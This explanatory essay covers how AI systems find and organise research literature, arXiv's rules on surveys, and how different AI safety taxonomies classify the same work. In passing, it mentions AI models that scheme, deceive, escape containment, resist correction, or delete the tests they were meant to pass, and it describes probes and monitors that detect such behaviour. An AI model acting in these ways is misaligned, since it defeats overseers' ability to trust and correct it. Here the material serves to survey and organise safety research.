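*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) tests separately whether AI systems can find the papers that experts consider essential and whether they can organise them. The team later added newer models. They chose 72 surveys from more than 200 about language models, all with many citations, a coherent scope and a diagram of their taxonomy. Annotators copied the diagrams and matched 3,815 cited papers to the categories in them, an average of 53 per survey.

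In the search test, seven research agents (products that search the web and write reports) received only a survey's topic. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 20.92% of the papers in the experts' set (its recall), or about 11 of the 53. Of the papers it listed, 29.29% were in that set (its precision). Google's Gemini found 15.23% and xAI's Grok 12.82%, while the other four agents found less than 7% each. In a later test of three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.14%, but these agents improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

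In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey whose papers it was supposed to find. It could in principle have followed that survey's references, which makes the low scores more surprising. But a paper outside the experts' set may still be relevant, and a second group of experts might have chosen a different set. The study's human baseline covers only the organising task, so it doesn't show how many of the 53 papers a second group would have found.

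For the organising test, the researchers gave models the titles and abstracts of the experts' papers and asked for a taxonomy. They measured agreement with the experts' groups by looking at every pair of papers. Let RI be the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both papers in one category or by separating them, and let E be the share expected by chance. The adjusted Rand index is

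ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E).

If two groupings agree on 90% of pairs and chance alone would give 85%, the index is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33%. The table shows average results for three of the models at their lowest reasoning effort.

| Taxonomy by | Levels | Categories containing papers | Categories with only one paper | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.43 | 15.9 | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.99 | 11.0 | 5.1% | 29.7% |
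| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.56 | 28.3 | 43.5% | 22.0% |
| Experts | 4.86 | 14.0 | 17.0% | – |

An index of 35% is no reason to think that models are worse than people at deciding which papers belong together, because people don't agree with one another much either. When two human annotators organised the papers from ten of the surveys, their index with each other was only 22.9%. Models reached 35.8% with the experts on the same surveys.

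The clearest difference is in depth. Across 70 runs, the models' trees averaged between 2.99 and 3.97 levels, and only two of the 72 expert trees fall in that range. The two annotators, who had the same instructions as the models, averaged 4.60 and 4.70 levels. Models can build deeper trees when asked, but the trees may be worse. When the researchers told GPT-5 how deep to go, it matched the experts' average of 4.86 levels, but its index fell from 29.0% to 14.7% and two-thirds of its categories contained a single paper.

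A shallow tree may list every topic without showing how they are related. A reader might see sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis in a long list and not learn that both are ways to decompose a model's activations.

The researchers also compared the headings above each paper in the two trees. In their measure, a matched pair of headings costs between 0 and 1, depending on how much the meanings differ, and an unmatched heading costs 1. If the total cost for a paper is J, the paper scores

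1 / (1 + J).

A tree with perfect headings but one level missing would therefore score 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. All 16 model configurations scored between 28% and 30%, barely above the 27.5% for a tree with no organisation. After the researchers reduced the experts' trees to the same depth as the models', the annotators scored higher than the models on all ten surveys, by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

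However, this measure depends mostly on wording. A tree with the experts' headings and randomly placed papers scored 77%, although it would be useless to a reader. The annotators' lead mainly shows that people choose headings closer to an expert's. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that a different taxonomy isn't necessarily wrong.

*TaxoAlign* (Lahiri, Hou and Sanyal, 2025) gives an example of how a model's headings can differ from an expert's. An expert survey of methods for generating images of people divided them into data-driven, knowledge-guided and hybrid methods, with further sections on applications and datasets. Tülu 3, a much weaker model than those in the table, was given summaries of the same papers and proposed "3D Models and Mapping", "Generative Adversarial Network" and "Data and Annotation" as main headings. The expert's division shows how the methods differ, while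 the model's headings mix a subject, a single technique and a type of resource.

### Do the citations support the text?

Zhang, Cui and colleagues had software check the citations in surveys on 20 topics. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the statements they accompany. IterSurvey scored 0.70 for recall and 0.64 for precision, so about three statements in ten lacked full support. On eight topics with no human-written survey, it scored slightly lower, at 0.67 and 0.60.

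IterSurvey's 30% isn't necessarily worse than the 16.9% of misstated claims in medical articles, because the software also counts a statement as a failure if its sources support only part of it. IterSurvey used GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, so newer systems may do better.

The researchers also had three language models compare the automatic surveys with human-written ones on ten topics. IterSurvey's surveys beat the human-written ones 60% of the time. This result deserves less weight than the citation check, because a survey can read well and still cite papers that don't support its claims. The models' rankings of the human-written surveys correlated at only 0.41 with the surveys' citation counts.

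These problems are hard for newcomers to a topic to notice. They can easily detect an invented paper by searching for its title, but they have to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't support a claim, and nothing in the survey shows which papers it has left out.

### arXiv's rules

In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the growing number of surveys to an attack that disables a website by flooding it with requests. They found 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title, and the number of these papers began growing faster around the time ChatGPT came out. They also found that more than five reviews of one new software standard, the Model Context Protocol, appeared within about a month.

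It is harder to tell how many of these surveys were written by language models. Lin and colleagues used detection software, and also found that among ten recent surveys on one topic, pairs shared an average of 60–70% of their references. They suggest that the surveys' authors may have relied on similar model-generated summaries, but admit that the overlap isn't proof. Careful authors writing about the same narrow topic would also cite many of the same papers.

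In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would take computer science surveys and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv wanted its volunteer moderators to spend their time on new research instead.

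The Decoder reported that the rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. It covers only computer science, though arXiv said other subject areas might follow. arXiv described the change as enforcement of an existing policy, under which moderators had accepted surveys at their discretion. arXiv's list of accepted material, *Policies for specific content types*, doesn't mention survey articles but allows books and book chapters that contain current reviews.

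In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Until then, an academic email address had been enough, according to Gault (2026).

In May, arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. CERN Courier (2026) reported that after the suspension arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from the author, typically for the next three submissions. Co-authors who agreed to be listed usually share responsibility.

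This rule targets carelessness rather than the use of AI, which arXiv permits if authors disclose it. But it may be hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson cited a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to preprint servers in 2025. Staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, other authors would have little reason to change.

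The latest limit applies to all subjects. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October each person could submit only two papers a month. Monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and had generated nearly 9,000 requests for support. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

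Avasthi (2026) noted that rejected submissions also count towards the cap. However, the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

### Consequences for AI safety surveys

The 2025 rule matters most for AI safety, because most of the field's surveys have appeared as preprints. It is unclear how the rule applies to documents that combine several kinds of work. Moderators would probably treat a study of co-author networks as research, since it presents new data, but they could treat a list of open problems as a survey, a position paper or both.

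Having fewer surveys could help newcomers. Lin and colleagues argue that students struggle to tell which surveys are trustworthy, and that many repetitive ones can make a neglected topic look thoroughly studied. It could also help researchers who submit good papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks.

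But peer review takes time, and AI safety research is growing fast. If the literature on a topic doubles every year, as safety papers at three large conferences nearly have, a survey that waits six months without revision will be missing

1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29%

of the papers that exist when it comes out. Authors can reduce this loss by adding papers while they revise. The rule also transfers work to journal and conference reviewers, who already spend time checking references in suspicious surveys.

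Survey authors who need to pass a journal's peer review may also be tempted to leave out blog posts or unusual topics such as agent foundations, which earlier surveys could include freely.

The barriers are higher for people outside universities. An independent researcher may have no colleagues who know how to get a survey accepted, and no paid time to answer reviewers. Stanford's computer scientists are invited to post surveys immediately in the Stanford Digital Repository and get a permanent identifier, but outsiders don't have this option. They can publish on a forum or their own website, but compilers who search arXiv may miss their work. The endorsement rule, by contrast, removed an advantage that people with academic email addresses had over everyone else.

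Other preprint servers face similar pressure. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

The monthly cap should matter less to survey authors, since few people write more than two surveys a month. It could still affect someone who submits a survey without proof of peer review, because a rejection would use up half of that month's allowance. Avasthi objects to both the survey rule and the cap, arguing that moderators' available time now determines how much science enters the record. The cap could limit a safety researcher who uses AI to run several sound experiments a month. But arXiv can't publish more papers than its moderators can check unless it checks them less carefully or finds a faster way to check them.

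There seems to be no public report of arXiv delaying or rejecting an AI safety survey under these rules. Authors rarely publicise rejections, though, and some may never have submitted their surveys. Broad surveys have continued to appear, including those by Cai, Barez and their colleagues in 2026. Someone could look for delays by measuring the time between the newest paper a survey cites and the survey's own posting on arXiv, then comparing surveys posted before and after October 2025.

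## How different taxonomies sort the same research

Experts who organise the same papers rarely arrive at the same categories. One reason is that a piece of research has several features, and any of them can be the basis of a taxonomy. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), for example, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception from a language model's activations. A linear probe multiplies a list of activations, h, by learned weights, w, and adds a constant, b:

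score = w · h + b.

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the model's answer.

A compiler could file a paper on probes for deception by problem (deception), by method (reading activations) or by the stage at which developers would use the probe (testing or deployment). The compiler could also file it by its theory of change, which is that people can stop a deceptive model if they catch it early enough. Sorting by how difficult the work assumes alignment to be is also possible, because probes for deception are unnecessary if models never deceive anyone and may fail against a model that can disguise its activations.

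### The main schemes

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) sorts research into five problems. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, and scalable oversight is needed when an objective is impractical to evaluate often. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern bad behaviour that arises from how a system learns. This arrangement helps readers look up a failure they have seen. Interpretability research is harder to place because it has no heading of its own and might help with any of the five problems.

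Safety researchers at DeepMind proposed three broader headings in 2018. Specification means defining what a system should do, robustness means keeping it safe when conditions change or someone attacks it, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. Side effects and reward hacking fall under specification, safe exploration and distributional shift under robustness, and interpretability under assurance.

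Hendrycks and colleagues divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Their monitoring category covers much of what DeepMind called assurance. They treat alignment as one part of safety, whereas Ji and colleagues use the word for their whole subject and make robustness one of its aims. Comparing the amount of "alignment" research in two overviews therefore requires checking what each includes under that term.

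Ji and colleagues sort research mainly by stage. Forward alignment, which means training a system to be aligned, covers learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. Backward alignment, which means gathering evidence about whether the system is aligned and governing it accordingly, covers assurance and governance. Each of these areas can serve several of the survey's four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). Interpretability is both an aim and a group of methods under assurance.

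The Singapore Consensus's first three areas, risk assessment, development and control, also roughly follow the stages of an AI system's life cycle. The fourth, societal resilience, covers harms that the first three fail to prevent.

In 2023, Gavin and his colleagues sorted research mostly by theory of change. Their four branches were "understand existing models", "control the thing", "make AI solve it" and "theory". Someone who doubts that people can solve alignment unaided might go straight to "make AI solve it", which includes scalable oversight.

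By 2025, Arb Research had replaced its division between understanding and control with one between black-box and white-box safety. Black-box researchers work mainly on a model's behaviour, while white-box researchers study its internals. Arb said it now grouped agendas more by type of solution and less by their leaders' charisma. But it kept "make AI solve it" and "theory", and added sections for evaluations and for work on multiple agents, so the taxonomy still sorts agendas by several principles.

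The boundary between black-box and white-box work is also loose. Unlearning is in the black-box branch, but the compilers describe five of its 18 listed works as mostly black-box and eight as mostly white-box. One entry on steering a model through its internal representations is in the black-box branch, while another, activation engineering, is in the white-box branch.

### Where the probe paper goes

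To see how much the choice of scheme matters, consider five other works from the 2025 review:

- *Liars' Bench*, a set of tests for lie detectors;
- *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a study of how models represent refusal internally;
- *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, on finding misconduct in a model's written reasoning;
- *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a set of behavioural tests for covert pursuit of a goal;
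- *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a method for supervising AI systems by having them argue.

The table shows which of them would be close to the probe paper in each scheme. Only Arb Research lists the probe paper. The other placements follow from the category definitions, and another compiler might choose differently.

| Scheme | Place of the probe paper | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Scalable oversight, as the closest fit | *Prover-Estimator Debate*, *Monitoring Reasoning Models* |
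| DeepMind, 2018 | Assurance | All except *Prover-Estimator Debate* |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Monitoring | *Monitoring Reasoning Models*, *In-context Scheming* |
| Ji and colleagues | Backward alignment: interpretability | *Geometry of Refusal* |
| Singapore Consensus | Control | *Monitoring Reasoning Models* |
| Gavin and colleagues, 2023 | Control the thing: prevent deception | *Monitoring Reasoning Models* |
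| Arb Research, 2025, first entry | White-box: lie and deception detectors | *Liars' Bench* |
| Arb Research, 2025, second entry | White-box: monitoring concepts | *Geometry of Refusal* |

The 2016 scheme groups the probe paper with *Prover-Estimator Debate* because both could help people supervise a system whose work they can't fully check. Ji and colleagues separate the two, treating debate as part of training and interpretability as a source of evidence after training. They would also put *Liars' Bench* under datasets and benchmarks, away from the probes it can test, although anyone building a lie detector needs both.

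The Shallow review also separated similar work when it changed its sorting principle. In 2023, its "prevent deception" category contained both lie classifiers and research on supervising a model's written reasoning. In 2025, the review put the probe paper in the white-box branch and *Monitoring Reasoning Models* in the black-box branch, because people can read a model's reasoning without access to its activations. A student of interpretability can now find relevant work more easily, but a funder who wants to catch deceptive models has to look in both branches, and also under evaluations for *In-context Scheming*.

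### Dalrymple's problems and Ngo's grid

Arb Research added two sets of labels to many of its 2025 entries so that readers could compare agendas from different branches. One set comes from *A list of core AI safety problems*, published in 2023 by David Dalrymple (davidad). The compilers guessed which of his 13 problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. The counts below are from *Orthodox Problems*, a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website.

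| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| AI systems with very different goals may all seek power and resources | 8 |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 |
| A system with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
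| Measures to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence about values | 3 |
| Humanlike minds and goals aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

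The counts total 128, and the three most common problems account for 79 (62%). The labels describe what an agenda could achieve at best, so the counts don't show that researchers have made the most progress on those three. The counts don't measure effort either. Under the most common problem, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, with an estimated three FTEs, counts as much as reverse engineering, with 100 to 200.

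A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had asked for a one-screen table with these problems as one axis. The same reader said their own work on collective intelligence was not really technical AI safety but addressed two of the problems, unsafe deployment by someone else and fairness. Classifying research by problem can show such connections even when a scope rule excludes the work.

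The other labels come from a grid in Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024). Its rows are engineering, which aims to make things work; behaviourist science, which studies how models behave; and cognitivist science, which studies the internal processes that produce that behaviour. The columns run from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour, which may be very rare.

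| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo says the exact placement of each subfield is subjective. For example, he puts adversarial robustness under engineering because the best defences seem improvised, even though some scientific work on the attacks is rigorous.

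Arb Research added a fourth row, mathematics and philosophy, and used the columns for its "target case", the assumed difficulty of alignment. In the worst case, models commonly seek power and deceive people without having practised. This is separate from whether researchers study average or rare behaviour. Ngo mentions red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as a way to find worst-case misbehaviour, but Arb Research gives its main red-teaming entry the target case "average". Both labels are reasonable, but they would seem contradictory to a reader who assumed they meant the same thing.

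Arb Research classifies lie and deception detectors as cognitivist science for the pessimistic case. This puts the probe paper in the same category as Scientist AI, a proposal led by Yoshua Bengio to build powerful systems that make predictions but don't act as agents, although the two agendas have little else in common.

A commenter on Ngo's post suggested replacing the contrast between cognitivist and behaviourist work with one between explaining a mechanism and merely recording a pattern. The probe paper might then move to the second group, because a probe uses a model's internals but can detect deception without explaining how the model produces it. The commenter also wanted an axis for whether research helps clarify what people want, because alignment involves both an AI system and a human.

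### Trees and tags

Suppose a compiler describes every paper by five features, such as problem and method, and that each feature has four options. With tags, 5 × 4 = 20 labels are enough to record any combination. A tree that splits on one feature at each level needs

4⁵ = 1,024

branches at the bottom to record the same information, and most of them would be empty. The compiler also has to decide which feature comes first. If it is the problem, work on probes ends up in several distant branches. If it is the method, work on deception does. Real compilers avoid the huge tree by using different features in different places, which is why the 2025 review has one section for a method and another for evaluations.

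Arb Research compromises with a tree in which work can appear more than once. The two entries that list the probe paper also have two other works in common. One of these, a post on 18 applications of deception probes, also appears in a third entry, on extracting latent knowledge. Listing work more than once makes it easier to find but harder to count. The 2023 edition was supposed to assign each piece of work to one cluster, but it listed activation engineering under both interpretability, with about 15 FTEs, and model edits, with about 20. The two entries cite nearly the same research, so their estimates probably overlap.

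Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten people in the same order and give the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. The compilers probably split one entry in two and copied these details. If so, the estimate for pragmatic interpretability includes people who do other kinds of interpretability research.

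Tags would remove the need to repeat entries, but readers would lose the overview a tree provides. Someone who doesn't yet know what a probe is can't search for that tag, but they can follow a tree from "white-box safety" to "lie and deception detectors" and see the alternatives on the way. A tree also gives readers a reading order.

Missing tags are also easy to overlook. The entry on lie and deception detectors is tagged with none of Dalrymple's problems, although "superintelligence can fool human supervisors" is an obvious match. A funder who filtered the review by that problem would get 26 agendas, but not the one on detecting lies. In a tree, all work needs a place, so work that fits no other category usually goes under "miscellaneous", where the compilers can see it accumulate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that much of that year's most interesting work was in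 this category, and treats this as a sign that its taxonomy was wrong.

### How specialists correct a draft

In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a postdoc at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) posted a draft with eight categories and asked for changes and additions:

1. Alignment
2. Security
3. Robustness and reliability
4. Interpretability and transparency
5. Formal methods and structured reasoning
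6. Evaluation and deployment
7. Model governance
8. Socio-technical factors

The postdoc based these categories on research areas rather than on dangers or stages of a system's life, and warned that some overlap. The probe paper could go under "behavioral analysis & probing" or "eliciting latent knowledge", which are both in interpretability, or under "runtime monitoring", which is in evaluation and deployment. A reader of the Shallow review would be surprised to find unlearning under interpretability, and agent foundations next to program synthesis under formal methods.

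The postdoc expected the draft to favour familiar areas and told readers not to treat the amount of detail as a sign of importance. A commenter who had made a taxonomy the year before suggested checking where the two differed. The postdoc replied that the earlier taxonomy concentrated on work at AI companies, while the new one leaned towards academia.

Another commenter put the draft into a spreadsheet with columns for others to fill in. These included each topic's theory of change, its main papers and surveys, the academic groups working on it, and whether academic work on it helps to reduce catastrophic risks. The commenter proposed rating the theories of change as "plausible", "hope" or "grand hope". These columns would make the taxonomy more useful without changing its categories, and no commenter moved a topic or questioned a boundary between categories.

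Specialists may find it easier to correct where a taxonomy places their own work than to judge the whole taxonomy. A reader of the 2025 Shallow review pointed out that a post about keeping an AI system's objectives within a healthy range, instead of maximising them, shared the motivation of other work in the review. The review lists the post under mild optimisation, but it is unclear whether the compilers added it because of the comment.

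Sorting the papers can also expose faults in a draft taxonomy. Arb Research's compilers split or merged many agendas as they worked, and expect to adapt their taxonomy again in later years.

### Can a taxonomy be neutral?

Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner of his grid and capabilities research as work near the top-left. He didn't intend the grid to be neutral, because he wants more researchers to move towards the bottom right. He considered sorting research by its effects instead, but effects are hard to predict. RLHF, for example, makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks.

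Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about what is likely to go wrong. Ngo reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects alignment to be very difficult, considers most existing research useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended work on RLHF. The two would sort the same papers into very different lists of helpful and harmful work.

Dalrymple's problems also reflect a particular theory, since he paired them with solutions from his own proposal, the Open Agency Architecture. For the problem that AI systems have reasons to resist correction, he suggested a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button, so that people could change course at regular intervals. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website calls the problems "noncanonical" and attributes them to one view of the field. The problem that has no agendas could therefore be a serious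 gap in research, or it could be a problem that few researchers outside this view believe exists.

The names of categories can imply a theory. Ngo argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that "goal misgeneralisation", the most common problem label in the 2025 review, is a confusing term because it suggests that there is a well-defined correct way for a system to generalise from its training. He also thinks that "scheming" and the distinction between misuse and misalignment are too vague to support clear thinking about AGI. A commenter disagreed about scheming, saying that researchers don't treat it as a yes-or-no category and can do useful experiments before settling what "alignment" means.

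People who compile taxonomies can at least avoid names that the researchers they classify would reject. The 2024 Shallow review replaced "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment" for this reason.

Sorting by method is the closest to neutral, because people who disagree about whether models scheme can still agree that a paper uses a model's activations. But the split between black-box and white-box methods also assumes that future systems will resemble current ones. Researchers on the High-Actuation Spaces agenda expect that probes and steering may not transfer if AI moves to very different hardware. They prefer to study a system's goals in a way that doesn't depend on how it is built. Arb Research lists their work under theory.

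A classification by method also leaves out what danger the work is meant to reduce, and a funder may want to know that most of all. Arb Research's problem labels add this information, but only from Dalrymple's point of view. The data are public, so people with a different theory could label the same agendas using their own list of problems. A funder could then see which agendas look useful under both lists.

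## What overviews count as technical AI safety

Before compilers can sort research into categories, they have to decide which research to include. For the 2025 Shallow review, Arb Research defined AI safety as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". The compilers then left out several kinds of work, although they consider much of it relevant to the overall risk:

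- misuse, policy, strategy and AI rights;
- general evaluations of capability;
- intelligence gathering from public sources;
- society's resilience to AI, and indirect risks;
- standards, legislation, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, which they see as closer to policy or to commercial products.

The table compares this scope with four others. One is from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed areas of safety research and the benchmarks (standard tests) used in them. "No" means the compilers excluded the topic, and a dash means they neither excluded it nor gave it a main heading.

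| Topic | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Gavin, 2023 | Ren and colleagues, 2024 | Arb Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No | No | – | Yes | Partly |
| Bias and fairness | No | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Adversarial robustness | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations of capability | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Governance tools | No | Yes | No | – | No |
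| AI welfare | – | – | – | – | No |
| Ordinary post-training | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Arb Research gets "partly" for misuse and for evaluations because its list includes work that its rule excludes. The list has entries on tests of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, filters that block jailbreaks, protecting open-weight models from malicious fine-tuning, and capability evaluations, the last with an estimated 100 or more FTEs. Many of these methods also address unintended harm. For example, a monitor that catches a malicious user may also catch a model that misbehaves on its own. Excluding all work on misuse would therefore exclude some work on unintended harm.

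### Why the 2023 edition widened from alignment to safety

Gavin wanted the first Shallow review to cover only technical alignment. People pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability. An evaluation can show that a model is able to write malware, for example, but it doesn't change what the model tries to do. So he broadened the review to the technical safety of AGI.

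He wrote that people like him had already half-abandoned the broader term "AI safety" because of "motivated semantic creep", meaning that others had stretched it to suit their own purposes. He expected the same to happen to "alignment", which was confusing and attracted money and goodwill.

A strict rule would also have required a definition of alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* quotes Grietzer and Jha, who advise against using the word because it has at least six meanings. One is preventing AI agents from taking over, and another is making AI good at solving problems as a user or designer specifies them. An engineer who gets a chatbot to format spreadsheets correctly is working on alignment in the second sense but probably not in the first.

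### Present harms

People who want a narrow scope can argue that a list needs limits and that other researchers already cover present harms such as bias. Gavin left out governance partly because he thought it already got enough attention, and Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from their second report partly for a similar reason. Another argument is that bias will go away without special effort. As models improve, they understand concepts such as racism better, so developers may be able to simply tell them not to be racist.

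Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that a narrow definition shuts out people who approach safety in other ways. Ren and colleagues include bias in safety. They compared 26 chat models and found that the more capable ones weren't consistently less biased, which is evidence against the idea that bias will go away as models become more capable. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current models are far more capable.

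It is hard to draw the line by when a harm occurs. A coding agent that deletes the tests it was supposed to pass harms its user now, but it also lets researchers study a problem that could be much worse in a stronger system. Someone deciding what to include could instead ask whether a method would still be useful for stronger systems, but researchers disagree in their predictions about that.

### Work without the label

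In 2023, Gavin did not look for research by academics and ordinary laboratories who didn't call their work alignment, although he thought there was a notable amount of it. The 2024 edition included a search of conferences and arXiv for such work, but still warned that much of it was hard to find. Parts of safety research had become mainstream, so many of the people doing it no longer posted on the forums.

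The case for including this work is that a method's usefulness doesn't depend on what its inventor calls it. The 2024 edition lists a grant programme, run by the US National Science Foundation with Open Philanthropy, that applies classical safety engineering to AI. One of its projects is titled "Autonomous Vehicles". Someone searching only for alignment research would probably miss that project, even if its methods for avoiding rare failures also worked for language models.

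The objection is that almost any work on reliability could then qualify. Arb Research's definition limits the field by requiring an intention to prevent large harms, but people compiling overviews have to infer intentions from what researchers write. Ren and colleagues point out that a grant applicant may describe ordinary capabilities work as safety research to appeal to a funder.

Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a famous safety researcher or a company's safety team wrote it. Arb Research's search could have this problem because it collected every paper by about 120 known safety researchers. The compilers then filtered the results for relevance, but a borderline paper by one of these researchers was still more likely to be considered than a similar paper by someone else.

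### RLHF and the apparent size of the field

Post-training teams use RLHF and related methods to make models helpful, which companies would want even if nobody worried about catastrophes. The best argument Gavin could find for counting this work as safety, given in the 2023 edition, is that developers can see and correct some of the ways a model exploits its training objective, which might greatly reduce the risk that it learns the wrong goals.

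Critics reply that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences is largely a way to make it more capable. The preferences are also mostly about commercial tasks, such as writing code and editing text. The 2024 compilers called post-training a "non-agenda" but included it.

Commercial value alone is a poor reason to exclude a method. AE Studio looks for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which improve both alignment and capabilities, because companies would have a reason to use them. A funder may still want to leave such work out of a count of neglected research, since companies are likely to pay for it.

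Arb Research's 2025 estimate for post-training and related work was more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff, so the estimated size of the field depends on how many of them are counted. The table adds different numbers of these staff to the sum of Arb's estimates for all the other agendas, counting "100+" as 100.

| Post-training FTEs included | Sum of low estimates | Sum of high estimates |
|---|---|---|
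| 0 | 1,142 | 2,872 |
| 500 | 1,642 | 3,372 |
| 1,000, as in the 2023 edition | 2,142 | 3,872 |

Including 500 post-training staff would make the field look 44% larger under the low estimates and 17% larger under the high ones. Including 1,000 would make it look 88% or 35% larger. These totals are not reliable headcounts, because some people are counted under several agendas and some agendas, including debate and agent foundations, have no estimate. The 500 post-training staff would equal about four-fifths of the 620 FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

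Other decisions about scope have smaller effects. If the compilers had applied their own exclusions and removed the entries on capability evaluations, weapons tests and filters against jailbreaks, the low total without post-training would fall by 210, or 18%.

### Safetywashing as a test of membership

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace verbal arguments about what counts as safety research with a measurement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a "safety" benchmark that any larger model would do better on. Ren and colleagues published the study in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference.

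First they gave each model a capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If B is the resulting table, with one row per model, and PC₁ is its first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, then model i's score is

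(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are n models and no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 80%. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

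The table gives some of their results for chat models. They scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
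| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resistance to automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated highly with capability. They therefore propose to define AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals that can be measured separately from general progress in capabilities. Under this definition, work to reduce sycophancy would count, but work that only raised a model's MT-Bench score would not.

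The result can depend on how researchers measure a property. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Let C be the model's stated confidence and p(C) the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

E[(p(C) − C)²] + E[p(C)(1 − p(C))].

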